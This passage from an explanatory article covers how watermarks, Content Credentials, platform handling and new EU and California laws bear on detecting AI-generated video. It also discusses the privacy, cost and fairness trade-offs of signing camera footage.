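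A negative result is much weaker evidence, because many generators do not use SynthID. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newsroom checks 1,000 fakes and 1,000 genuine clips. If 300 of the fakes came from tools that use the watermark, and it remained readable in 90% of those, the newsroom would detect 270 fakes and miss 730. Even with no false alarms, a clip with a negative result would have a 42% chance of being fake, down from 50% before the check.

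Researchers are developing other watermarks for text-to-video models, including *SKeDA* (2026). More watermarks would help only if checking tools could read them all. People who run an open model on their own computers may also face no practical pressure to keep its watermark on.

### What platforms keep and show

Content Credentials usually disappear when someone screenshots, re-encodes or uploads a file, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A clip may therefore have valid credentials on its maker's computer but none in the copy people see online.

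In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with Content Credentials to eight large social platforms. Only YouTube indicated that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where a casual viewer could easily miss it. The other seven gave no indication, even though the Post used the ordinary upload process and did not try to hide the video's origin. One video is a small test, and platforms may have improved since.

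A platform can read the record before compressing the video, show a label and attach a new signed record to the compressed copy. The platform would then vouch for the copy, as a police force does when it blurs a face. This needs no new science, so the poor results seem to come mainly from design and incentives.

### The EU and California rules

*AI Identity* (2026) names Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 942 as two laws that require machine-readable disclosure of AI-generated content. The main dates are these:

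| Date | Whom it affects | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Companies releasing new generators in the EU | Mark generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them |
| 2 August 2026 | People and organisations using AI professionally in the EU | Disclose deepfakes |
| 2 August 2026 | Generators with more than a million monthly users in California | Add hidden disclosures, offer a visible label and provide a free detection tool |
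| 2 December 2026 | Generators already on the EU market before August | Meet the EU's marking duty |
| 1 January 2027 | Large online platforms in California | Show users provenance data that meets accepted standards, and do not knowingly remove it |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of new cameras and phones for California | Let users include provenance data in what they record |

The EU originally planned to apply its marking duty to every generator from August. The Digital Omnibus, the same amendment that banned nudification apps, gave existing generators four more months. The European Commission has drawn up a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. Under the first draft, from December 2025, companies would combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark, because no single technique was good enough.

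California's platform rule could make the most difference to fake CCTV and bodycam clips because it covers uploads, where so many provenance records are lost. But it cannot restore a record that was missing before the upload. SB 942 itself applies to large services, so it leaves out many small tools.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act lists audio, images, video and text, and California's SB 942 lists images, video and audio. Neither law clearly covers 3D movement, because a file of joint positions is none of these in the ordinary sense. The rules might apply once someone renders the file as video, but by then the company that generated the movement may not control the video.

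The EU's duty to disclose deepfakes does not apply to people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so it would probably not cover a pupil who animates a classmate to harass them. Obviously artistic or satirical works need only a disclosure that does not spoil the work, which is a reasonable answer to concerns about parody.

### Privacy, cost and unsigned footage

A signature that leads back to one camera could expose whoever was holding it, which is a serious danger for someone filming police violence or a bombing in Iran. C2PA lets people remove some details, such as location, after recording. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the current method leaves those details open to undetected changes and suggest using additional signatures instead. A system could also show what type of phone a file came from without identifying the individual phone. These concerns are weaker for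 a shop's fixed camera, whose owner and position are usually known.

Signatures add little data to video. Axis puts the increase at 27 kilobits a second for video at 30 frames a second with one-second groups, which is about 0.3 gigabytes a day per camera. Two-second groups reduce this to 17 kilobits a second. Replacing cameras that cannot sign, updating recording systems and training staff will probably cost far more than the extra data. An organisation could reasonably start with the cameras most likely to provide evidence, such as those in custody suites, and add signing elsewhere when it replaces old equipment.

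The most serious objection is that people may start to distrust genuine footage that has no signature. Almost every existing recording lacks one, including the bystander videos of the Minneapolis shootings. Witnesses with cheap phones would be at a disadvantage against police forces and companies with modern cameras, and anyone caught on unsigned video would have a new excuse to call it fake.

It is best to draw conclusions from a missing signature only where there should have been one. If a police force says all its cameras sign their footage, an unsigned clip from one of them needs an explanation, but an unsigned phone video does not. The Minneapolis videos were effective evidence without signatures.

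People can also protect unsigned footage after recording it. Starling Lab, a research centre associated with Stanford University, has preserved police bodycam videos obtained through public records requests, and its *Narrative Watch* describes using hashes and signatures to verify archived files. A signature added at the archive cannot show what happened to the file before it arrived. But if a witness deposits a video within an hour of an event, anyone who calls it fake has to explain how someone made it so quickly.
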